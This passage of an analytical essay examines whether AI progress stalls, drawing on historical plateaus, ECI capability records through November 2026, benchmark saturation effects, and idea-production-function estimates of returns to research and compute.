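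AI recovered when researchers turned from handwritten rules to programs that learned from data. Expert systems, the method that had stalled, never recovered, though their rules became a feature of other products, such as Oracle's database software. This case supports the argument that progress resumes after plateaus only if progress is measured across AI as a whole.

### Neural networks before 2012

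By the 1990s, networks designed by Yann LeCun and trained with backpropagation could read handwritten digits well enough for banks to use them on cheques. But for about the next fifteen years, most researchers preferred other methods, which were easier to train and did about as well on the small datasets of the time.

No single measure covers that whole period. The closest is the error rate in the ImageNet competition, which began in 2010 and required programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program made five guesses for each photograph and was marked wrong if none of them was correct. The winner's error rate was 28 per cent in 2010 and 26 per cent in 2011. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won with 15.3 per cent, while the runner-up, which used older methods, had 26.2 per cent.

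AlexNet was in many ways an old design, and its success came mostly from more computing power and more data. LeCun's best-known digit reader, from 1998, had about 60,000 weights and was trained on 60,000 small images. AlexNet had 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million photographs, which took about six days on two gaming GPUs. It did include some newer ideas, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising the photographs. But in 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had already set a record on handwritten digits with plain backpropagation, a large network, artificially distorted copies of the training images and a GPU.

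The GPUs and the photographs came largely from outside AI. Chipmakers had developed GPUs for video games, and people had posted the photographs online for their own purposes. AI researchers today can expect less outside help, because AI already accounts for most of the spending on the chips it needs, and developers increasingly pay for new data.

### The reported slowdown of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024 Bloomberg reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had fallen short of the company's expectations, and other reports described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (May 2026), which discloses that a chatbot wrote it, still repeated these claims as signs that scaling had reached its practical limits.

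This time, the models can be compared on the ECI, a scale on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 137.6. That was almost nine points more than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of nine months earlier, but five points less than o1, which OpenAI had released two months before. OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that rewards correct answers, and the model learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. A larger pretraining run had still produced a better model, but using computing power for reinforcement learning had produced a bigger improvement.

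The table follows the record score from GPT-4 to November 2026, leaving out some of the records in between.

| Date | Record holder | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 1.3 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 22 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 13 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 7 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 27 |
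| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 27 |

By this measure, AI did plateau for about a year after GPT-4. The record rose by only 1.4 points in those 13 months, the flattest stretch in the table. That is well within the margin of error, since the 90 per cent interval for GPT-4 Turbo runs from 123.0 to 128.8. The reports of a wall came later, during one of the fastest rises.

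A milder lull followed in 2025, when the record rose at about half its usual rate between April and October. Landymore recalls that GPT-5's launch in August revived talk of an AI winter. Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence in November, and by December the record had made up most of the lost ground.

None of this disproves the narrower claim that pretraining itself was yielding less. Epoch AI finds that the best models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. Meta's Llama 3.1 models allow a rough check because Meta trained all three sizes on similar amounts of text. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 10.1 points, or about 11 per tenfold increase in compute. Going from 70 to 405 billion added 3.5 points, or about 5 per tenfold increase. This fits the reports of diminishing returns, but the margins of error for the two larger models overlap, and Meta used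 the largest model to help train the smaller ones, which narrows the gap between them and the largest.

Epoch AI estimates that the record score on the ECI as a whole rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A later fit, which starts with the first reasoning models in September 2024, gives 14 points a year. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. According to Epoch AI, growth in the time horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024.

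Epoch AI says that the acceleration roughly coincides with reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. On the ECI, however, the faster pace begins five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which set the record in June 2024, was not a reasoning model. Something else must have contributed, perhaps better data or other changes in post-training. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain, because Epoch AI warns against relying on its estimates for models from before 2023.

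The latest scores are above the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November 2026, against a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The trend through the earlier reasoning records, which rises 14 points a year, would have reached about 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 is roughly five months ahead of it. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point. A second came within days, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched the score, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*. Epoch AI had also just changed its statistical method, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

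So a new idea, and more computing power to exploit it, kept progress going in 2024 and 2025. According to Smith's summary, the AI100 panel's report of November 2026 describes the same shift towards reasoning and inference-time compute (the computing power a model uses while it answers). The panel can therefore be right that the old form of scaling is running out even though the ECI shows no slowdown. The panel also expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues.

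The newer method, reinforcement learning, may have benefited from starting small. If a developer uses 1 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, it can increase the former a hundredfold while only doubling its total. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. A new method can thus hide a limit on computing power for a few years without removing it.

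### What the remedies had in common

| Stall | Measure | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks after 1969 | None | About 17 years | A new idea |
| Expert systems | Investment and research interest | Late 1980s to mid-1990s | A switch to learning from data |
| Neural networks before 2012 | ImageNet, but only from 2010 | About 15 years | Mostly more compute and data |
| Pretraining, 2024 to 2025 | ECI | No plateau in the record | A new idea and more compute |

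The earlier stalls give little reason to expect that a pause will last only a few months. A stall today may be shorter than those were, however, because far more people are now searching for new ideas. If progress depends on how many ideas researchers test, the small group that worked on neural networks in the 1970s might have needed decades to try what a large laboratory now tries in a year.

That reasoning assumes the laboratories keep their funding during a stall. Bengio considers a stall unlikely, but he told The Guardian, in remarks Landymore quotes, that one could bring a financial crash because the people putting trillions into AI expect advances to continue at about the current pace. The AI100 panel found that AI "is not yet paying its way", as Constantin reports, which leaves developers dependent on investors' expectations, much as the expert-systems companies were. In both earlier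 winters, funding fell after the leading method disappointed people, and the search for its successor slowed.

### False plateaus and false leaps

Some stalls appear only in test scores. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) plotted yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on AI rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He concluded that research effort was bringing diminishing returns.

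Scores on the exam had little room left to rise. The best score was about 44 per cent in 2020 and 60 at the end of 2021. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4, which left at most 13.6 points to gain, so no later year could match the earlier rise of about 16 points. The share of remaining errors that a new model eliminates is a better measure of progress. Going from 44 to 60 removes 29 per cent of the errors. If the 3.6-point gain took the best score from 88 to 91.6, it removed 30 per cent. The record on the ECI, which includes harder tests, rose by more than 12 points between December 2024 and December 2025. El Louadi's spending figures raise the separate question of how much progress each dollar buys, which can't be answered with scores so close to the maximum.

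A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose a model's ability, *x*, rises by exactly one unit a year, and that its score on a test is

score = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

where *x* = 0 is the ability needed to answer half the questions.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score | 5 | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 | 98 |
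| Gain | | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 | 3 |

Ability rose at the same rate throughout, but looking only at the first four years would make progress seem to be taking off, and looking only at the last four would make it seem to be stopping. Epoch AI avoids much of this problem by fitting such curves to many tests at once, so that harder tests still separate the models when easier ones no longer do.

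The highest possible score can also be hard to determine, because tests contain mistakes. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in several popular tests, from 2 per cent in the mathematics part of MMLU to 42 per cent in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. If the answer key is wrong for 5 per cent of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95 per cent. An invalid question may only be ambiguous, though, so the share of invalid questions does not directly give the highest possible score.

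New tests produce the opposite illusion. Their designers want room for improvement, so they choose questions that current models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, excluded questions that leading models could already answer. Suppose designers start with 1,000 questions, of which one model answers half correctly, and keep only the 500 it gets wrong. That model scores zero on the new test. A second model that is no better overall might get 100 of the remaining questions right because its strengths are slightly different, and its score of 20 per cent would look like a breakthrough.

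Tasks with many steps also exaggerate progress. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time completes a ten-step task only 3 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per step it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent, 35 per cent. Equal gains in reliability per step thus produce larger and larger gains on the whole task, which makes the improvement seem sudden.

A test score can rise quickly and then stall because it is near the maximum. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 60 to nearly 100 per cent in a single year. The next year's gain is bound to be close to zero, even if models become much better at programming.

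### How often technologies stall

AI provides only four cases, so other technologies offer a useful comparison. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examines 11 series of measurements, including the efficiency of tractors and power stations, the height of buildings, the span of bridges and the land speed record. The series contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted 5 to 78 years and averaged 20, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21.

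The plateaus total 376 years and the periods of progress about 460, so these technologies spent around 45 per cent of the time on a plateau. On average, one plateau began for every 26 years of progress. If AI behaved like the technologies in this sample, it would have about an 18 per cent chance of entering a plateau of five years or more within the next five years.

Half the plateaus lasted 18 years or less, and four lasted only five years. Progress resumed after at least 14 of the 18 plateaus, which supports the weakest version of the argument, that stalls usually end. Three were continuing when the data ended, so their true lengths and the average are greater than the list shows. One of the three is the record for the highest altitude reached by people, which had stood since 1970.

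AI Impacts did not compare the rate of progress before and after each plateau, but one of its examples shows how much the two can differ. The intensity of the brightest artificial light did not change for 17 years from 1943. Lasers then increased it by a factor of ten billion in 16 years, after which it did not improve for another 19 years.

AI Impacts suggests several causes for the plateaus, and only some fit the argument from untried methods. A basic design may reach its best possible form, so that progress restarts when a new design replaces it. But several plateaus fall in the Second World War, when engineers had other priorities. Cheap fuel gave tractor makers little reason to improve efficiency, and nobody builds a longer bridge merely to break the record. Stalls in AI caused by a lack of ideas might therefore be rarer than the 18 per cent figure implies, though stalls caused by a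 lack of money might not be.

AI Impacts took some of its series from a 1981 book on technological innovation, but most came from its own search for sudden jumps in progress, and a technology that advances in jumps will have flat stretches between them. The researchers identified the plateaus by eye, without statistical tests, and listed none shorter than five years. A lull like the one after GPT-4 would have been too short to include, so we can learn almost nothing from the data about how common short pauses are.

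### Technologies that never recovered

Selection has a larger effect on the analogies people use in argument. Someone looking for a technology that overcame its limits will think of computer chips because chips kept improving and became important. Technologies that stalled and never recovered are usually less well known.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose 100 technologies stall and 50 of them recover. If people remember 40 of the recoveries but only five of the failures, then 89 per cent of the cases they remember are recoveries. The AI Impacts data reduce this bias but do not remove it, because they include only technologies with decades of measurements, and few people keep measuring a technology that failed early.

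The history of AI stalls is subject to survivorship bias. The term "AI winter" implies that a recovery followed, and people study those winters now because the field eventually succeeded. If neural networks had never worked, the perceptron would be an obscure machine from the 1950s, and nobody would cite the stall that followed it as temporary. The specialized workstations built for expert systems did disappear, but people who argue that AI progress resumes after plateaus seldom mention them.

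The chip industry supports two different analogies for AI. In 2003, an observer would have had good reason to expect both clock speed and transistor density to keep growing exponentially, but only density did. People who compare AI with chips nearly always mean density, but they could not have known in 2003 to choose it, and nobody can yet say which of the two AI will resemble.

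## What each unit of research effort yields in AI and in chips

Transistor density kept doubling after clock speeds stalled, but only because chipmakers kept expanding their research. How steadily AI can progress likewise depends on how much extra research effort it takes to maintain a given pace. Economists study this with an idea production function, an equation that relates a technology's progress to the research behind it and the level it has already reached.

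### The idea production function

Most studies of AI use a version from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, who later developed the cookbook model of recombination:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of the technology, such as transistor density or algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and *R* is research effort. The full equation also has a constant, which sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra effort helps at any one time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles a year's progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes values below 1 to duplicated work.

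The exponent β (beta) determines how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* shows its effect on percentage growth:

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can produce the same percentage growth forever, however advanced the technology becomes. If β is above zero, the growth they produce slows as the technology improves. Suppose that β and λ are both 1 and that 100 people improve a technology by 20 per cent a year. Once it is twice as good, they improve it by only 10 per cent a year, and restoring the old rate takes 200 people.

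Steady progress therefore requires growing effort whenever β is above zero. For the growth rate of *A* to stay constant, R^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of effort and the second at β times the growth rate of the technology, so

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

and therefore

λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

Economists call λ/β the return to research. If effort grows by 10 per cent a year and the technology by 20 per cent, the return is 2. This calculation needs only the two growth rates, not separate values for λ and β, but it holds only when progress is steady.

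When λ is 1, the equation also means that *A* is proportional to the total research done to date raised to the power λ/β. Kortum's model of random draws gives the same result if the tail of the distribution is a power law, with a return of 1/*a*, so a high return corresponds to a heavy tail.

### The return in each field

According to the study by Bloom and colleagues, chip density grew by 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by 6.8 per cent. The return, meaning the ratio of the first rate to the second, was about 5. Their narrow definition of chip research implies a return of about 7, and their broad one about 4.6.

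Cunningham and colleagues estimate a return of about 1 for AI. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the ratio of their growth rates is ln 3 ÷ ln 3. The table uses logarithmic growth rates, so a yearly tripling appears as 110 per cent.

| | Growth of the technology | Growth of research effort | Return to research | Extra effort needed for each further doubling |
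|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 35% a year | 6.8% a year | About 5 | 14% |
| AI algorithmic efficiency | 110% a year | 110% a year | About 1 | 100% |

The last column matters most for keeping a trend going. To deliver each doubling on time, chipmakers needed 14 per cent more research effort than for the previous one, while AI developers would need twice as much.

Research effort in AI consists of researchers, experimental compute and the computing power that runs AI systems as research assistants. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of these inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. They assume that a laboratory spends its budget sensibly, so that an input with 70 per cent of the budget contributes 70 per cent of the effect of expanding all inputs together. For example, a laboratory that spends 30 per cent on staff and 70 per cent on computing increases its effort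 about 3.2-fold if it doubles the staff and quadruples the computing.

Nobody outside the laboratories knows the actual shares, but they make little difference to this estimate because staff and computing power both grew roughly threefold a year. However, the staff figures count all employees, including those in sales and administration, and the computing figure covers all the world's AI chips, not just those that laboratories use for experiments. The efficiency figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, whereas the effort figures come mostly from 2022 onwards.

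Growth in the third component may already have changed the result. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues note that this implies effort grew much faster than they assumed. If efficiency growth did not speed up to match, the return is now below 1.

Higher estimates of efficiency growth would raise the return. At the tenfold yearly gain that Ho guessed in 2026, with effort still tripling, it would be 2.1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training adds a threefold yearly gain on top of the threefold gain in pretraining, which would make the return 2. The 2.1-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues found would lower the return to about 0.7. All three returns are well below 5.

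The two estimates also use different measures of effort. The chip estimate is based on research spending, so a company that spent the same amount on computers each year would show no growth in effort, even if the computers became faster. The AI estimate counts computing power, so faster machines raise effort even when spending stays the same. This makes effort appear to grow faster in AI, which lowers its estimated return.

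A rough correction narrows the gap. Performance per dollar has recently improved by 49 per cent a year, so a laboratory that triples its experimental compute each year only has to double its spending on compute. If computing were the whole research budget, effort measured by spending would double each year, and AI's return would rise from 1 to about 1.6. Alternatively, if a tenth of chip research effort was computing power that grew as fast as chip density, the return for chips would fall from about 5 to 3.6. In either case, the return for chips would still be more than three times AI's.

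### If research effort stopped growing

The difference matters most if effort stops growing. Suppose that research effort in both fields stays at its current level for ten years and that λ is 1. Under the idea production function, the technology improves by a factor of

(1 + growth rate of effort before the freeze × years)^(return to research)

For chips this is (1 + 0.068 × 10)^5.15, or about 14. For AI it is (1 + 1.10 × 10)^1, or about 12.

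| Years without growth in effort | Chip density | Chip density on the old trend | AI efficiency | AI efficiency on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4× | 1.4× | 2.1× | 3× |
| 3 | 2.6× | 2.9× | 4.3× | 27× |
| 5 | 4.5× | 5.8× | 6.5× | 243× |
| 10 | 14× | 33× | 12× | 59,049× |

In the first year of a freeze, the loss in chip density would be too small to notice. After ten years, density would still be growing by 23 per cent a year, down from 42 per cent before the freeze. AI efficiency would fall below its trend almost at once. Its growth rate would halve within 11 months and be less than 10 per cent a year after ten years.

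The bracketed part of the formula shows why, because it measures how much the freeze years add to all earlier research. After a long period of growth at 6.8 per cent, ten more years at the final level add only 68 per cent to the accumulated total, but with a return of 5 that produces a 14-fold improvement. In a field where effort has tripled every year, each further year at the final level adds 110 per cent, but with a return of 1 efficiency rises only in proportion.

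A lower λ would make the slowdown smaller, because past growth in effort would have contributed less. If λ were 0.5 and the returns stayed the same, ten years without growth in effort would raise chip density 20-fold and AI efficiency 42-fold. AI efficiency would still be less than a thousandth of its trend level.

Whether AI progress can be as steady as progress in chips depends partly on how long research effort can keep growing. The semiconductor industry sustained growth of 6.8 per cent a year in research effort for decades. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers that tripled its staff every year would need 59 million of them after ten years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of the world's total research effort at less than 5 per cent a year. If AI research eventually grew only that fast, AI efficiency would double about every 14 years at a return of 1. Chips improved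 far more slowly than AI algorithms do, but they needed much less growth in research effort.

The equation gives more support to the claim that progress resumes at its former rate, provided that the growth of research effort resumes too. Suppose that a financial crash stops the growth of AI research effort for three years, after which effort triples every year again. With λ and β both at 1, efficiency growth falls from 200 per cent a year to 29 per cent by the end of the freeze. It recovers to half of its former rate, measured in logarithms, about 13 months after effort starts growing again, and then approaches the full rate. Every later milestone still comes later than it would have without the freeze.

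### Estimates from other kinds of software

Dividing one growth rate by another can give badly wrong answers. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested the method on Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved continuously since 2013. They measured Stockfish's efficiency by how much less computation it needed for the same playing strength, and research effort by the number of test runs its developers completed each day.

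Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, and dividing the first by the second suggests a return of 2.4. But progress in chess was uneven, with a jump in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted the whole equation to 255 measurements, allowing for random jumps, and got a return of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, about a third of the figure from simple division. The figures of 5 for chips and 1 for AI also come from simple division, so either could contain a similar error.

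Four other fields had too little data for this approach because Erdil and colleagues knew only each field's average rate of improvement over a period of years. For each field, they measured effort by counting the authors who had published on the subject. They then started from a very broad range of possible returns and calculated how much the single observation narrowed it.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Period | Median return | 90% interval |
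|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012 to 2022 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015 to 2019 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solving logic puzzles (SAT) | 2 years | 1997 to 2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998 to 2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The entry for reinforcement learning measures how much experience a program needs, not how much computation. SAT solvers look for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a set of logical conditions, and linear programming finds the best plan under constraints such as a budget. The high return for SAT solvers deserves less weight than the others because Erdil and colleagues derived the doubling time from Moore's law and a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

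Counting authors ignores the growth in the computing power each author used. That would make the returns look higher, and it may help explain why computer vision has a higher return than chess, where the measure of effort was the number of tests. Erdil and colleagues give growing experimental compute as an example of an input that is easy to overlook when studying software.

Later work on AI relies heavily on these results. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses a return of 1.25 for software based on them, and allows for roughly a tenfold range in the parameter it derives from this figure. Cunningham and colleagues cite both Erdil's study and a 2025 report by Eth and Davidson for the conclusion that past progress in software would not have sped up by itself with a fixed amount of research, which is what a β of zero or more means.

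The chip estimate is also weaker than its long record suggests. Erdil and colleagues re-examined Bloom and colleagues' data on productivity in the whole American economy and could not statistically rule out that research effort had no effect. Effort and productivity had both risen so smoothly that 67 years of data were about as useful as three independent observations for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues say a similar criticism applies to Bloom and colleagues' other cases, which include chips.

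The return of 5 is meaningful only if research affected chip density. It probably did, because engineers had to solve one problem after another to keep the industry on schedule. But that evidence comes from knowing how chips are made, since two smooth curves are not enough to establish which one drives the other.

### Most research computing goes to experiments

AI laboratories use far more computing power for experiments than for training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. About $500 million of that, or 10 per cent, paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating synthetic training data and other development work.

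To reach the figure of 90 per cent, Epoch AI took press reports of OpenAI's total spending on computing and subtracted an estimate of what it would have cost to train each model that OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025. The remainder includes trial runs in preparation for a final one, and would also include any large model that OpenAI trained but never released, so some of it is not experimental compute in the strict sense. Cunningham and colleagues report that similar studies found comparable proportions at Chinese companies and in the development of OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

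With these proportions, a developer could still enlarge its final training runs if its supply of computing power stopped growing. Raising their share of that supply from 10 to 50 per cent would make them five times as large, equivalent to almost a year and a half of growth at threefold a year. But the developer could do this only once, and it would cut the computing power for experiments by 44 per cent, which would slow the search for better algorithms.

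Experiments also make it expensive to triple research effort. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That total includes the cost of serving customers. If it tripled each year for three more years, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

If computing power becomes scarce, laboratories might hire more researchers, who could design experiments more carefully and run only the most promising ones. Whether this would work depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a laboratory raises its use of computing power per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power. The two inputs replace each other easily when σ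 is above 1, and work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses, when it is near zero.

Suppose researchers and experimental compute matter equally at the start, and a laboratory gets 100 times as many researchers but no more computing power. If σ is 2.6, its effective research effort rises about 35-fold. If σ is 0.5, effort almost doubles, and if σ is zero, it does not rise.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the data give a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and computing power good substitutes.

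But if some ideas show their value only near full scale, the relevant quantity is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute of its largest training runs. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers because models grew faster than the price of computing power fell. When Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimate on this basis, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would contribute almost nothing without extra experiments.

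The same data thus support opposite conclusions, depending on whether research needs raw computing power or experiments at close to full scale. The answer may lie between the two. Small experiments can sometimes predict the results for large models, and a laboratory that can learn as much from a run at a thousandth of full scale can run a thousand times as many tests with the same computing power. But very small tests would understate the benefit of methods like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

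The data are also too weak to decide between the two models. No company had published how much compute it used for research in these years, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that research used nine times as much compute as training. Because their method compares changes, using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed the same. If it shifted, both results could be wrong, and the one for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption makes the number of those experiments constant.

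Whitfill and Wu obtained broadly similar results when they left out some years, used only DeepMind's data or measured wages differently. But in one test with different computing prices, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1. Their finding that the two inputs are good substitutes is therefore less secure than its small margin of error suggests.

Laboratories could settle the question by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI systems in place of the extra staff. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

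### Forecasts if computing power grows more slowly

The effect of a slowdown in computing power on AI capability depends on this unsettled question. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume the worst case, in which experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research and nothing can substitute for it. They measure capability by METR's time horizon.

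In their model, a slowdown does double damage. Slower growth in computing power means slower growth in training compute, and because experimental compute slows too, algorithmic efficiency also grows more slowly. If all computing power grows at the rate *g*, then in the long run

growth of effective compute = g × (1 + return to research)

With a return of 1 and computing power that triples every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. If the growth rate of computing power halves on a logarithmic scale, to 1.7-fold a year, effective compute grows threefold a year. On the same scale, progress slows by half, whereas it would slow by only a quarter if algorithms kept improving at their old rate.

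Whitfill and colleagues use past trends to convert effective compute into a time horizon. From 2019 to 2025, computing power and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. In their model, this is possible only if the horizon rises by a fixed percentage for every 1 per cent of extra effective compute. If computing power grew half as fast, the horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

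Whitfill and colleagues checked the relationship in two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope fitted the data well across about four orders of magnitude of compute, explaining 91 per cent of the variation within each family. The curve flattened slightly for the largest models, which they attributed partly to the way Meta divided compute between model size and data. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95 per cent. They don't regard the evidence as decisive, and any remaining flattening would make the slowdown worse than they predict.

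The forecast is based on press reports of OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, and assumes that computing power per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. Under these plans, computing power grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. A model that completes them 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend implies. This delay is longer because the milestone is further away, so more of the progress towards it comes after the slowdown begins.

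*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, is less pessimistic. It predicts that limits on computing power will slow the trend somewhat, but that more investment in better algorithms will make up part of the loss. If only experimental compute mattered, that investment could help only by buying more of it, so the disagreement again depends on σ. Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version of their model in which researchers contribute. In that version, the forecast stays the same if hiring slows along with the growth of computing power, which they consider plausible, but progress slows less if laboratories keep hiring.

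Growth in the time horizon had already sped up in late 2024, so the month-long milestone may come earlier than either date in the forecast. The acceleration also fits poorly with the model, in which the horizon can grow faster for long only if computing power does too. If growth in the leading laboratories' computing power did not speed up enough to explain the change, new methods made the same growth in effort yield more, at least for a while.

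Even on the pessimistic assumption that research depends mainly on computing power, a slowdown would not necessarily produce a plateau. If spending stopped rising but computing power still grew by 49 per cent a year, then with a return of 1, algorithmic efficiency would grow at the same rate. Effective compute would grow 2.2-fold a year instead of ninefold, and progress that once took a year would take about two years and nine months.

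## Whether researchers explore enough different approaches

Estimates of research effort count people and computing power, but not how many different approaches researchers try. A field can double in size without testing more approaches. Suppose there are 1,000 possible approaches and 1,000 researchers, each of whom picks one at random. They will cover about 632 approaches, because some of them pick the same one. If 900 of them choose among the 100 most popular approaches and the other 100 choose among the remaining 900, they will cover only about 195. If another 1,000 researchers join and all choose popular approaches, the field still covers about 195.

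New researchers have good reasons to choose popular methods. A popular method already has working software, standard tests, reviewers who understand it and employers who want experience with it. Someone who tries an unfamiliar method bears most of the loss if it fails, while everyone else can copy it if it works. This crowding lowers λ in the idea production function, so each increase in effort yields less.

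### How attention has narrowed

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for this kind of crowding in 7.2 million English-language computer-science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They argue that each AI breakthrough attracts researchers and so depletes the variety of ideas that the next one would have to come from. They consider AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and, more recently, large language models.

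To measure attention, they picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and counted how many papers shared each keyword each year. They calculated the Gini coefficient of these counts, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all the mentions. It stayed near 0.26 until 2017 and rose to 0.33 by 2025. In a simplified field where one fifth of the keywords are equally popular and the rest are equally unpopular, the same rise would take the popular fifth's share of mentions from 46 to 53 per cent. The number of papers had been growing long before 2017 without any such rise in the coefficient, so growth in papers alone is unlikely to explain it.

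Researchers also moved into AI from other subjects. Lu and colleagues labelled each author by the area in which that author published most each year: AI, systems (such as networks, databases and security) or theory. Of 918,862 changes of label, 54 per cent were moves into AI. The other 46 per cent include all moves out of AI, so moves in outnumbered moves out by at least 70,000.

This is weaker evidence of crowding than it sounds, because it covers all 36 years, not just the period since the transformer. The AI category also includes fuzzy logic, medical imaging and QR codes, so someone who moves into AI has not necessarily joined the work on language models. Other fields may still be losing people who are hard to replace. Other things being equal, authors were most likely to move into AI about 32 years after their first paper, a stage that Lu and colleagues call mid-career.

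Peer review may add to the narrowing. In 73,089 reviews written for 45 conferences and workshops, reviewers' confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Some conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom submitted ten times as many papers as the others. Accepted papers clustered around the tastes of those five, and did so more tightly when the rule was stronger. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation only illustrates a possible mechanism. They gave reviewers' taste 7.5 times as much weight as the quality of the paper.

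### Counting active ideas

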